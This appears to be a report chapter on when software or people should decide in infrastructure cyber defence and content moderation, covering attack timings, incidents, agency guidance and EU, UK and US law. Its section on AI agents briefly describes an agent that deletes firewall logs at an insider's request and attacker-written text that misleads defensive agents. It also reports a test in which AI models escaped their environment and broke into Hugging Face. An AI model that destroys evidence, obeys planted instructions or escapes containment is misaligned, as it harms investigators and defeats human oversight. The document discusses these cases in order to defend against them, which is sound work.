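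Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a more automated operation. On a server that the attackers had left exposed, Google's analysts found a system that needed no human approval at any step. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote an attack and ran it.

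The most useful official figure for attack times comes from the FBI, which found that some intrusions using the AI-driven tool ARTEX took less than three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Vendors report shorter times. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and movement to another system. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a case of rapid data theft, and MeriTalk reports Elastic's figure for stolen passwords and other credentials.

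| What the figure covers | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Initial targeting to privileged access, some ARTEX intrusions | Under 3 hours | FBI |
| First access to another system, average for criminal intrusions in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| First access to another system, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| First access to the start of data theft, one case | Within 4 minutes | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
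| Infection to use of stolen credentials, average | 8 minutes | Elastic (vendor) |

Both vendors sell products that promise a faster defence, and they mostly see attacks on their own customers. Their figures may still be right, but an average doesn't show how many attacks a person could stop in time. If the average breakout time is 29 minutes, an analyst who can isolate a machine within 20 minutes might be in time for most intrusions or only for a few slow ones. CrowdStrike also describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the time fell from about 48 minutes, a drop of about 40%.

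None of the figures measures the time to physical damage. An intruder who has moved between office computers may still be far from reaching a pump. The evidence for the premise that minutes matter is therefore much better for business networks, where theft can begin almost at once, than for plant machinery.

There is less evidence on how long people take. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but a draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists approval chains among the hardest gaps in defence. The briefing draws partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security.

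Better preparation can shorten an hour's delay while leaving the decision to a person. Suppose an analyst spends 45 minutes gathering evidence, ten finding a manager with the authority to act and five deciding. If software gathers the evidence in a minute and the manager has authorised the analyst beforehand, the analyst can act after six minutes. That is soon enough to stop an intruder who needs half an hour, but not one who needs 27 seconds.

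A late response can still achieve a lot, since isolating the tenth infected machine may save the other 990. Defenders can also slow an attack by making the network harder to cross. Roth wants companies to remove every service, plugin and old password they can't justify keeping. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go, partly because they use up an attacking agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These measures help whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, and they don't require trust in defensive AI. The NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against such attacks, but thinks it needs time to mature.

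### Why speed doesn't justify stopping the service

The argument for letting software act without waiting for a person is strong for blocking an address or isolating an office laptop, because waiting could let an intruder spread and a mistake loses someone an hour's work. It is much weaker for stopping a water supply, where a mistake does far more harm and a fast, less disruptive step often removes the urgency. If software cuts off the infected laptop within seconds, people may have hours to decide whether the pumps are in danger.

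An intruder might already be sending dangerous commands to the equipment. If a physical limit is about to be crossed, the safety instrumented system should stop the process, whether the cause is a broken valve or an intruder. That is a good reason to keep the safety system separate from the network the intruder may control. It does little to justify giving a security program a second off switch, which would act on much less certain evidence and which an attacker could trigger on purpose.

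The Colonial Pipeline attack shows how much disruption a precautionary shutdown can cause. The company carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network. A control-room supervisor ordered work to stop, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down the whole pipeline. It stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and many filling stations in the south-east ran out.

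Investigators later found no sign that the intruders had reached the systems controlling the pipeline. The supervisor couldn't have known that at dawn, and continuing to pump could have been dangerous if they had, so the shutdown was a reasonable decision. Software could have ordered it an hour earlier, but the intruders had been in the network for at least eight days. An hour would have made little difference to the attack and none to the shortages. Earlier detection would have helped more, as would a tested way to isolate the pipeline's controls from the infected network and keep pumping.

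### Running while cut off

CISA asked infrastructure operators to prepare for that in CI Fortify, an initiative it launched on 5 May 2026. According to POWER, its planning assumption is that during an international conflict attackers will already have some access to a utility's OT network, and that the telephone, the internet and suppliers may all be unavailable.

The guidance has two goals, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting OT from business and outside networks while still delivering the service. Operators should identify their most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, set a level of service for them and prepare for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". Recovery covers what to do if isolation fails. Staff should document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. They also need to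 know which systems won't restart without an outside connection, for example because the software has to check its licence with a remote server.

This preparation changes the ranking of defensive actions. At a utility that has never tried it, separating OT from the business network might stop the service, so only a senior manager should order it. If another utility has run that way for a weekend without trouble, the same action is nearly as reversible as isolating a server, and the duty analyst could reasonably have the authority to take it. The exercise would also show whether the utility's security software works when isolated. Cloud-based software could no longer monitor the plant once someone cut the connection.

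Disconnecting a network doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage raises this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, arguing that operators also need controls within the isolated network. His company has an interest in selling them, but the objection follows from CISA's own assumption about attackers. Isolation can stop an intruder from sending new commands from outside, but it can't stop malicious software that is already installed, so the utility also needs its plans for manual operation.

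On 23 December 2015, intruders who had entered the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies months earlier took over the control systems and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers from the control room. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but two months later the companies were still working without some of their automation.

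A patient investigation might have found the intruders in the months before the attack, but once the breakers began to open, there was little time to intervene. Automatic containment would have had to recognise that commands sent through the operators' own software, with genuine passwords, came from someone else. Recovery depended on breakers that still worked by hand and on people who knew how to use them. A utility that replaces its field crews with remote control may not notice that it has lost this means of recovery until it needs it.

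### The same mistake on every machine

As with Meta's bug, one fault in security software can affect every machine at once. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the source of the breakout figures, sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

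The CrowdStrike update made the program look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and an automated check had failed to catch the error. Many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to remove the faulty file by hand. Reversing the update looked easy for CrowdStrike but was hard for a hospital with thousands of crashed computers.

The hospital also had little say in the update. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but CrowdStrike sent this kind of update directly to all of them. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped before reaching the rest. The company later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them.

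No attack was under way that day, but automatic containment carries the same risk. Suppose a program wrongly isolates an average of 1% of a company's 5,000 laptops a day. That could mean 50 laptops every day, which the help desk can handle. The same average could also mean none for 99 days and all 5,000 on the hundredth, because a new rule has mistaken an ordinary Windows file for an attack.

Limiting how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would contain the second kind of failure. It would also slow the response to an attack that really was spreading to hundreds of machines, so the software should alert a person as soon as it reaches the limit. That person can, for instance, phone the vendor or another company to ask whether they are seeing the same alarm, which the software may be unable to do.

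CISA advises organisations to install security updates promptly, but the FBI advises them to check updates first and be ready to remove a harmful one. The FBI's advice is part of a campaign described in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. Attackers can now automatically turn a published update into an attack, so a company can't spend weeks testing it. The company could follow much of both agencies' advice by installing the update on a few machines and waiting some hours before installing it on the rest.

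### Rules for AI agents

AI agents are harder to predict than programs with fixed rules. The main official advice on them is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026).

The agencies want a person to give approval before an agent takes any action that would have a high impact or be hard to reverse. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. Organisations should classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

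In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the evidence an investigator would need. If the agent had been free to judge which tasks needed approval, it might well have treated deleting the logs as routine cleanup. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

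Attackers can exploit a defensive agent in the same way. It reads emails, logs and web pages, and an attacker may have written some of them to mislead it. Slankamenac therefore advises against relying on written instructions to restrain the agent. A company that never wants an agent to delete a server should withhold that permission, so that the agent can't do it even if an attacker's text persuades it to try.

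The guidance suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderately important decisions, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Adding agents, like adding a second human reviewer, helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes, so the agents should use different models and separate evidence.

The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would rule out much of cyber defence. ASD (2026), the Australian intelligence agency that includes the ACSC, was more encouraging on 24 July. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ASD thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It still wants approval points for riskier actions, a way to halt the agent, and the ability to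 review its actions and, where necessary, reverse them. It also thinks an agent should gain autonomy only as confidence in it grows.

The two documents are consistent if an agent investigates and takes only the containment steps its designers have classed as minor. ASD doesn't specify how much evidence would justify more autonomy, and evidence will build up much faster for some actions than for others. A large company might review hundreds of laptop isolations in a few months. If it practises separating OT from the business network four times a year, it will have seen the agent do so only 20 times after five years, never during a real attack. On ASD's principle, the agent should soon gain more freedom to isolate laptops but almost no additional freedom to disconnect OT.

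### Authorising a response in advance

Someone can approve each response case by case, or authorise in advance which actions another person or a program may take in a whole class of cases. Authorising in advance lets her decide calmly, ask engineers what would break and test the action before anyone needs it, but she loses the chance to notice that a particular case is unusual.

In its November alert, CISA advises organisations to choose authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A person still acts in each case, but she doesn't need a manager's approval first. A company can give software the same kind of authority, so that no person is involved in the individual case. Whether a person or software acts should depend on the action's place in the ranking and on whether anyone is on duty.

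A water utility might set these rules for the night. Software may isolate any office laptop for an hour if it finds signs of a stolen password, up to 20 laptops. The duty analyst may isolate office servers and disable any account except those in the control room. She may also cut the connection between OT and the business network after telling the control room. Only the shift supervisor may stop the pumps for security reasons, and a named deputy takes over if she doesn't answer within ten minutes. The safety system can still stop the pumps at any time.

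Each isolation expires after an hour, so a mistaken one ends even if it is forgotten. But an intruder could wait for the hour to pass, so the analyst would have to review each isolation before it expired. The rules also go out of date as the network changes. If the utility starts using an office server to send readings to the control room, the analyst's existing permission to isolate that server becomes dangerous.

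In its campaign, the FBI asks organisations to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency and to require human approval for important AI decisions. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, specifically mentions deciding who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. These requests conflict only if a company hasn't settled which decisions are important. Once it has, AI can act immediately on the others.

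A list of permissions may not be enough for a small utility. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who says that someone who receives a warning at 2 a.m. may have to work out what she can disconnect without interrupting the water. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, adds that such utilities may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. An employee who is asleep, or doesn't know what depends on a machine, can't make good use of her authority to disconnect it.

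Both men want the government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. A shared centre would have the staff to respond, but they would know less about each plant than its own operators do, and one wrong instruction could affect every utility the centre served. A utility could let the centre isolate office computers immediately but require it to contact someone who knows the plant before cutting the connection to the pumps.

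## What the law requires of human involvement

Three European Union laws limit which decisions a platform or a water utility can give to software, and each requires human involvement at a different point. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person a decision affects. The Digital Services Act requires people to help handle complaints about moderation. The AI Act regulates the design and use of certain AI systems, including some that protect infrastructure. Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR. The United States has no general rule but has strict rules for particular industries.

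### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs.

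Moderation can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR because posts and account records are usually personal data. A ban that ends a small business's income probably affects its owner significantly, while hiding one comment probably doesn't. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, which had automatically reduced the visibility of a user's account. The court found the effect significant, partly because he used the account professionally.

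In infrastructure, Article 22 matters mainly when security software acts against an individual, for example by locking an employee out of her account. The GDPR's introductory text mentions that a law may authorise automated decisions to keep a service secure and reliable. An employer can use this exception only if such a law exists.

### When a score becomes the decision

The most important ruling on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.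 It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose much of their protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

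The score was formally advice, but the banks' use of it turned it into a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of that use. The same score might therefore be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only advice when another weighs it against other evidence. The Court didn't set a percentage of cases in which a bank must follow the score for it to count as a decision.

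If a security company sold a platform scores for accounts that may belong to terrorists, and the platform banned nearly every account with a high score, the security company would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. The ruling is harder to apply to a platform that uses its own classifier, because the platform both makes the decision and knows how it calculated the score. The Court's broad definition of a decision could still cover the classifier's output, but there would be no gap between two companies to close.

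In February 2025, the Court ruled on how much companies must explain, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Later that year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit card applications.

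In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would let companies rely on the contract exception in more cases.

### Adding a person in name only

A company can't avoid Article 22 by employing someone just to pass on the software's answer. In joint guidance, European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the software's output without real influence on the result. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide from a research project, summarises what the authorities expect when someone asks for human intervention. The reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything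 the affected person has added.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that its staff had taken part in decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. A company therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers do, as well as a rule that they review decisions.

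### Removals and complaints on platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows software to make the first decision to remove a post. Article 17 requires the platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of software to detect the post or make the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. They can also complain about account suspensions, reduced visibility and a platform's refusal to act on a post they reported. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rules.

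Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". In the Indian case described earlier, the platform automatically closed both the user's report of an AI-generated image and the appeal. If this happened in the EU, the platform could defend automatically closing the report much more easily than automatically closing the appeal.

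In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. The finding does not address whether a person reviews the appeals, but it matters for human review because a reviewer who has only the information the software used has little reason to reach a different answer. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges.

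### How much a person must do in each complaint

It is unclear whether Article 20(6) requires a person to examine every complaint. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that it doesn't. They point out that people can supervise at a higher level, and that the Act's introductory text calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems", not of each complaint. They also think reviewing every complaint would mostly add to the number of overworked, badly paid moderators who approve whatever the software decided.

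Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller group of better-trained and better-paid experts who examine representative samples of decisions, find out what triggered the software and correct the cause of its mistakes. If the software confused news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, an expert would identify the features that distinguish them, and engineers would use that feedback to improve the system. Griffin and Stallman make an exception for users who lose their accounts. Except in narrow cases such as spam, those users should be able to communicate with a person who can review the ban properly.

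The wording of Article 20(6) also supports a stricter interpretation. It forbids platforms from making "decisions" on complaints solely by automated means, and a platform makes a separate decision on each complaint. If software rejects a complaint that no person sees, it is hard to identify any part of that decision that wasn't automated. The introductory text can help a court interpret the article but can't override it. On the other hand, EU lawmakers did not repeat in Article 20(6) the more direct wording of the Copyright Directive, which states that decisions to remove or block uploaded works "shall be subject to human review".

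Having people review every complaint is more practical for videos than for comments. Griffin and Stallman report that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users appealed 3% of both, roughly the rate for YouTube's videos in 2020, and each reviewer handled 400 complaints a day for 65 working days, YouTube would need about ten reviewers for the videos and more than 1,300 for the comments. Even if each video took ten minutes, fewer than 100 people could review the video appeals. The number of complaints could therefore justify lighter review of comments, but it is a poor reason to leave video appeals to software.

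Sampling is probably the better way to find a mistake that affects thousands of users, but it does not help a wrongly treated user outside the sample unless the experts reopen similar cases. A platform could have a person look briefly at each complaint and have experts study a sample in depth. That would satisfy either interpretation if the brief look were genuine.

The GDPR may require individual review even if the Digital Services Act does not. If an automated ban significantly affects a user and the platform relies on the contract exception, Article 22 gives her the right to human intervention in her own case. Having an expert check a sample of other users' cases does not satisfy that right.

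### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires more of human overseers but applies to fewer systems. Article 14 covers AI that the Act classifies as "high-risk", which doesn't include content moderation. The European Parliament wanted to add the software that social media platforms use to recommend posts, but negotiators left it out.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

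Baum and Laux contrast Article 14, which concerns whether oversight is effective, with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns whether a person took part in the decision. They conclude that a well-prepared overseer who can intervene may protect people better than an approver whose presence is a formality. Regulators' guidance and the Uber judgment narrow the difference because they also take more than a person's presence into account.

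Article 14 doesn't define "effectively" numerically, so a company doesn't have to show that its overseers catch 80% of errors, or any other share. Baum and Laux warn that such a threshold is hard to set when nobody can establish what is safe enough. Being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since training students about it in the flight experiment didn't help them notice events the system had missed.

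### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The Act lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples in its introductory text include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task for a person.

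This list doesn't include fuel pipelines like Colonial's or ordinary chemical plants, but AI that protects a pressure vessel could be high-risk under separate product safety provisions. The Act doesn't count systems that only carry out rules written by people as AI, so it doesn't cover a conventional relay. Replacing the relay with a learned model could bring the same function under Article 14.

The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also narrows the definition of "safety component". The new definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

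Recital 55 of the original Act states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. At a water company, an AI system that shuts a valve when it predicts dangerous pressure would probably be high-risk. A system that cuts off a control-room server when it detects a possible intruder probably would not be, although a mistake could leave the operators unable to see what the pumps are doing. A system that detects both equipment faults and intruders isn't used "solely" for cybersecurity, so it might still count as a safety component. The recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, and a court would have to reconcile it with the Act's definition of a safety component.

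Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, covers many of these operators. It requires them to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Their senior managers must approve the security measures. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each act of containment, so managers could approve a policy under which software isolates servers by itself.

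### The postponement to December 2027

The duties for infrastructure systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them so that technical standards and other help with compliance would be ready first. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among the uses for which the duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI safety components under product-safety laws begin on 2 August 2028.

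The delay could last much longer for individual plants. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Industrial equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, so a private utility that installs an AI safety component in mid-2027 might still be using it in 2040 without Article 14 ever having applied to it.

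### The United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Since the change took effect in February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three old exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, which might include posts that reveal a user's religion or politics.

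The new law defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, older guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, described such decisions as having no human involvement. The new wording makes it harder to treat a token approval as a human decision. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can make regulations specifying what counts. But a platform now has less reason to pretend that a person decided, because it can usually automate the decision if it provides the safeguards.

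### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans a right to a human decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, whether a person or software made the choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in its feeds. The Court did not settle whether that protection would still apply if a platform's owners left it to AI to decide what was hateful, a question Justice Barrett raised in a separate opinion.

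California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. These rules cover areas such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, but not content moderation.

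Infrastructure operators have binding duties, some of which require automation. Federal nuclear regulations require reactor protection systems to start automatically when needed to keep the fuel within its design limits. They also allow staff to depart from licence conditions in an emergency when immediately necessary to protect the public, but at least one licensed senior operator must approve first. Mandatory grid standards require automatic load shedding when frequency falls too far. Since the Colonial attack, federal directives have required major pipeline companies to separate their control and business networks so that the controls can keep working safely if an intruder gets into the business network.

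Recent advice on AI is mostly voluntary for private companies. It includes the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the 2026 guidance on AI agents and CISA's CI Fortify initiative. A utility that lets an agent disconnect its plant without approval would be ignoring this advice but wouldn't necessarily be breaking the law. Federal agencies have less freedom because an April 2025 White House memorandum requires human oversight of their "high-impact" AI, a category that generally includes safety-critical infrastructure functions.

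### A reviewer with five seconds

The laws on human involvement treat two hypothetical cases very differently. In the first, a moderator confirms 99% of the removals that software proposes, spending five seconds on each. In the second, an electrical safety system acts within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

| Rule | Five-second reviewer | Safety system too fast for intervention |
|---|---|---|
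| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not real human involvement if she has no influence; applies only if the effect on the user is significant | Normally doesn't apply, because there is no decision about an individual |
| Digital Services Act, first removal | Allowed even without her, if the platform gives the required reasons | Doesn't apply |
| Digital Services Act, complaint | Open | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Doesn't apply to moderation | Doesn't apply to fixed logic; open for a learned model |
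| UK data law | Open whether she is "meaningful"; automatic removal usually allowed with safeguards | Normally doesn't apply |
| US federal law | No general requirement for a human reviewer | Allowed, and required for some functions |

The two numbers don't prove that the reviewer has no influence. If 99% of the software's removals are correct, a perfect reviewer would also confirm 99% of them. Five seconds may be enough to recognise a copy of a banned image, but not to read a long post and decide whether it quotes a slur to condemn it. The platform could test her influence by adding removals it knows are wrong to her queue. If she catches most of them, the platform has good evidence of real involvement under the GDPR and UK law, but if she confirms 99% of them, the software is making the decisions.

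The European database of moderation decisions wouldn't show the difference. Platforms label each decision as fully, partly or not automated, and would probably label hers as partly automated. The 43% figure given earlier for fully automated decisions may therefore leave out many that a person barely considered.

If she handles complaints in the same way, her click might formally comply with the ban on deciding them solely by automated means. But the platform also has to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, and a five-second review is hard to defend if the user has written a page of explanation. Under Griffin and Stallman's interpretation, her click would be unnecessary, but the platform would need qualified people who could find and correct patterns of error. A platform that employed only reviewers like her could fail their test even though a person had handled every complaint.

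### A safety system too fast for anyone

A conventional relay that disconnects a power line raises no problem under the AI Act. If a utility replaced it with a learned model after December 2027, the model would probably be a high-risk safety component. Article 14's human oversight requirements would then apply, but nobody could reverse the model's decision before the line disconnected.

Article 14 probably does not require that a person be able to veto each disconnection. The delay would defeat the system's purpose, and lawmakers who put electricity safety components on the high-risk list presumably expected some of them to act quickly. Article 14 also allows oversight to vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An engineer might therefore satisfy it by monitoring the model's performance, changing its settings and withdrawing it from service if it behaves unexpectedly. An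 engineer who chose the settings years ago and never looks at the results would not be an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition.

The requirement that an overseer can stop the system safely can also be difficult to meet. Switching off a model that recommends maintenance usually does no immediate harm, but switching off one that protects a power line leaves the line exposed to the next fault. The utility would need backup protection, such as the old relay, or would have to disconnect the line whenever it switched off the model.

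## Why people disagree about who should decide

Laws that require human involvement rarely specify what the person is meant to achieve. If a platform promises that an employee will confirm every account ban, a user may welcome this because she wants mistakes caught. The platform's lawyer may want a named employee to have made the decision, and a trade union may want to protect reviewers' jobs. If the employee then approves every ban within a second, the lawyer and the union could both be content, but the review won't catch the mistakes the user was worried about.

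### Nine reasons to involve a person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play. The table applies them to a removed post and to an electricity substation that security software has isolated after detecting a possible intruder. The substation still supplies power, but the control room can no longer operate it remotely.

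| What the person is for | A removed post | An isolated substation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | Restores a post that quoted a slur to condemn it | Realises that the "intruder" is a technician doing maintenance, and reconnects the substation |
| Resilience when the system fails | Stops the software when a bug removes thousands of harmless posts | Drives to the substation and works the circuit breakers by hand |
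| Justifying the decision | Tells the author which rule the post broke and why | Explains to the regulator why the evidence called for isolation |
| Respecting dignity | Hears the author's side before judging her | Has little to do, because the decision judges nobody |
| Accountability | Answers for a wrongful removal | Answers for a blackout that the isolation prolonged |
| Standing in | Lets the platform show that somebody is checking | Lets the utility show an auditor that somebody is checking |
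| Friction | Slows mass removals so that fewer mistakes spread | Makes the software wait before it isolates a second substation |
| Being a "warm body" | Keeps a reviewer's job in existence | Keeps a night operator's job in existence |
| Interface | Helps the author put her appeal in a form the software can use | Tells field crews in plain words what the software has cut off |

These roles require different powers. As Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the software reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame may just need to be present.

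The roles can also conflict. A utility may want an operator to slow the software down in case it isolates healthy substations, but the same delay gives a fast intruder more time. Preserving a reviewer's job doesn't help users if she makes more mistakes than the software would. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role they have in mind. They thought the oversight rule in the draft EU AI Act mixed two aims, correcting errors and protecting dignity.

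### Fewer mistakes

Some people argue from accuracy that whoever makes fewer harmful mistakes should decide. They point to tests showing that software makes fewer such mistakes than people in a particular kind of case, or that people make fewer. This argument can support either side, but only for the kind of case tested.

The evidence favoured human decision-makers in Michigan, where the unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect fraud. With no human involvement, MIDAS charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a very high error rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

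The best objection to the accuracy argument is that people often disagree about what counts as an error. Both sides in Michigan could agree, because a person either had or hadn't committed fraud. Crootof and colleagues distinguish factual errors from decisions that are correct in general but wrong in the circumstances, and from decisions that fit the data but reproduce an unjust bias. A platform that counts only factual errors may report a low error rate to users who are complaining about the other two kinds.

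Moderation has many such disputes. Stenzel and colleagues cite the "OK" hand emoji, which expresses approval in the United States but is offensive in Brazil. They also report that platforms often delete feminist or queer material as nudity while misogynistic posts continue to spread. Companies in richer countries largely write the rules and choose the categories the software learns. The people affected by a removal may therefore consider it a mistake even when it follows the platform's rules.

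Whether software or human reviewers are more accurate can depend on whose answers count as correct. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 posts, and the platform compares their answers with those of its own policy staff and then with those of a local panel. If the staff and the panel disagree on 120 posts, the software could score higher against one set of answers and the reviewers against the other.

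| | Agrees with policy staff | Agrees with local panel |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 950 | 870 |
| Human reviewers | 900 | 900 |

The software does better by the first standard and worse by the second. This could happen if it was trained on the policy staff's past decisions and matched the staff's judgment on 100 of the 120 disputed posts, while the reviewers split evenly.

A defender of the accuracy argument can reply that 880 of the 1,000 posts aren't in dispute, so the platform should at least use accuracy to decide who handles those. The platform could also publish its results by several standards. If the software did better by all of them, critics would need a different objection. This is a good reply, but it requires the platform to let outsiders decide which answers count as correct under some of those standards.

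Inspection settles more cases in infrastructure protection than in content moderation, but not all. Suppose a utility isolates a substation because it sees a 10% chance of an intruder, and then finds none. Engineers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the isolation was a mistake, because some judge it by the outcome and others by the risk at the time.

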